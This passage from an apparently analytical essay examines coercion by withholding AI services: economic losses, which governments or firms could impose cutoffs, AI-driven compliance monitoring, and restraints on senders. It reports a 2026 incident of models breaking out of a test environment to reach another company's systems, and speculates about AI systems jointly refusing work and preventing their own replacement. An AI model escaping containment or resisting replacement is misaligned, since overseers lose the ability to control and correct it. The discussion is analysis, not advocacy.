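If rival AI services are available to buy, the loss over the year is less than two weeks of output. If new compute must be built to replace the withheld service, the loss is about 20 weeks, which is far worse than anything Germany's forecasters feared in 2022.

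The faster case resembles a cutoff by a single developer. The slower one would require something like an American order to all developers and cloud companies at once, against a country with few chips of its own. The target would still have open-weight models, but not enough machines to run them. Even then, 2,015 is probably too high, because a government left with a tenth of its country's compute could keep much more than a tenth of the benefit by giving hospitals and payment systems priority over advertising.

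The difference between the two cases also depends on how long the sender can keep withholding AI services. Over the first four weeks, the target loses 138 in the faster case and 212 in the slower one. If the target expects the sender to give up after a month, it has only slightly more reason to yield in the slower case.

### Who could carry out the threat

The United States government is best placed to withhold AI from another country. It could order every American developer and cloud company to cut off the target on the same day, and it could keep new chips from the target while the cutoff lasted. China has similar authority over its own companies, but it can do less to withhold models that foreigners have already downloaded. A government could also withhold AI from people at home, where it has police and courts to enforce its demands. Iran set a small-scale precedent when it sold better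 internet access to people it trusted.

A single company has much less leverage. Its customers can move to competitors, its home government can order it to restore service, and a foreign government can fine it or take its property. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile because they have borrowed far ahead of their earnings. A company can still refuse particular uses, as SpaceX did in Ukraine, but this doesn't give it the power to make a country obey.

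If the leading developers withheld their services together, their customers could not avoid the cutoff by switching between them. But any developer that broke the agreement would gain the others' customers, and competition authorities could prosecute them all. A government order would achieve the same result without requiring the companies to trust each other.

A few executives or engineers might manage a cutoff if they controlled the systems that grant access. According to the disputed account of the Kherson outage, Musk told an engineer to cut the coverage. Sustaining a cutoff would be much harder if colleagues, directors and courts objected, unless the group had locked everyone else out. AI could help the group by doing work that would otherwise require staff. Small groups have usually needed many people's cooperation to rule, and with capable AI they might need far fewer, which is one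 reason to worry that AI might concentrate power.

AI systems might one day withhold their own work. Copies of a widely used model might all behave alike without having to recruit one another, as human conspirators must. But people could retrain the model, restore an earlier version or switch to another developer's model, so a lasting refusal would need several different systems to act together or a way to stop people from replacing them.

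There is little evidence that current AI systems would withhold their work to bargain with people. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue", because the models were pursuing their assigned task and the operators had failed to contain them. The incident shows that AI systems can get past restrictions while doing a task, but not that they would refuse to work in order to gain leverage.

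### What could make AI different from earlier supplies

An AI provider can cut off individual accounts, but to coerce people this way it must check who has complied. Canada's banks needed the police to do that. AI could make such checks much less work. A model can read what a person writes and judge whether it supports a banned cause, so whoever orders the cutoffs could demand more than simple acts such as paying a debt. The provider already sees much of this writing, because people bring it their drafts, plans and questions. The same service would then produce both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, watching what passes through a hub and shutting people out of it.

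Cheap monitoring would still produce errors. If a model checked 30 million people each month and wrongly judged 1% of them disobedient, 300,000 obedient people would lose their service. The more often that happens, the less reason anyone has to obey. People could also avoid discussing politics through the service, or use an open-weight model on their own computers for anything sensitive. The provider could not monitor what they said or did elsewhere unless it also had access to phones, messages or cameras.

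AI could also make the sender less dependent on the target population's work. Iran's blackout was expensive partly because millions of Iranians earn their living online. If AI did most of that work for the government, a long shutdown would cost the government less. Strikes would be less effective for the same reason. But senders still need people to maintain power stations and data centres, so a population that can interrupt either has some bargaining power.

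A sender that no longer needed people's work might have less reason to coerce them, though it could still want their votes, their land or their silence. It might instead exclude them. That would be terrible for them, but it would not be coercion, because nothing they did would restore the service.

Finally, a sender can keep using the AI it withholds. Russia gained nothing on the battlefield from the gas it didn't sell to Germany. A government that cut off another country's AI could still use its own models for hacking or weapons design, so the target would face a stronger opponent as well as a shortage. That would help the sender win by force even if the target never complied.

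### What would hold a sender back

Lost revenue is a fairly weak restraint on a developer. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion. If 5% of that came from a country with an annual output of $2 trillion, cutting the country off would cost Anthropic about $62 million a week. If the country relied on AI as heavily as the one in the last example, it would lose about $21 billion in the first week, more than 300 times as much. The more serious risk for the developer is that customers elsewhere would also leave. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, though the June order showed that a government can override commercial interests.

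The target's government could seize foreign-owned data centres on its territory. The owner could encrypt or delete its models, but the government could install open-weight models on the same chips. A large foreign data centre therefore gives its host some protection, if the owner cannot disable the chips remotely and local engineers can keep them running. Most countries have little to seize, because only about a tenth of frontier compute is outside the United States and China.

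A cutoff has less effect if competitors remain free to sell. Competitors also have an incentive to prepare for the next cutoff, much as Russia, China and Europe built alternatives to GPS. Some critics conclude that controls on AI models are futile, because software spreads and American restrictions on encryption exports had largely collapsed by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that controls that fail slowly can still do great harm for months or years. In the slower example above, the target loses 601 in the first 12 weeks alone.

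The sender's own staff might refuse to take part, but a company needs few people to cut off millions of accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly objected to the order but still carried it out within hours. Refusal would matter more in a long cutoff, when engineers could resign or leak a model's weights. A single leaked copy would let the target run the model it had lost, if it had enough chips.
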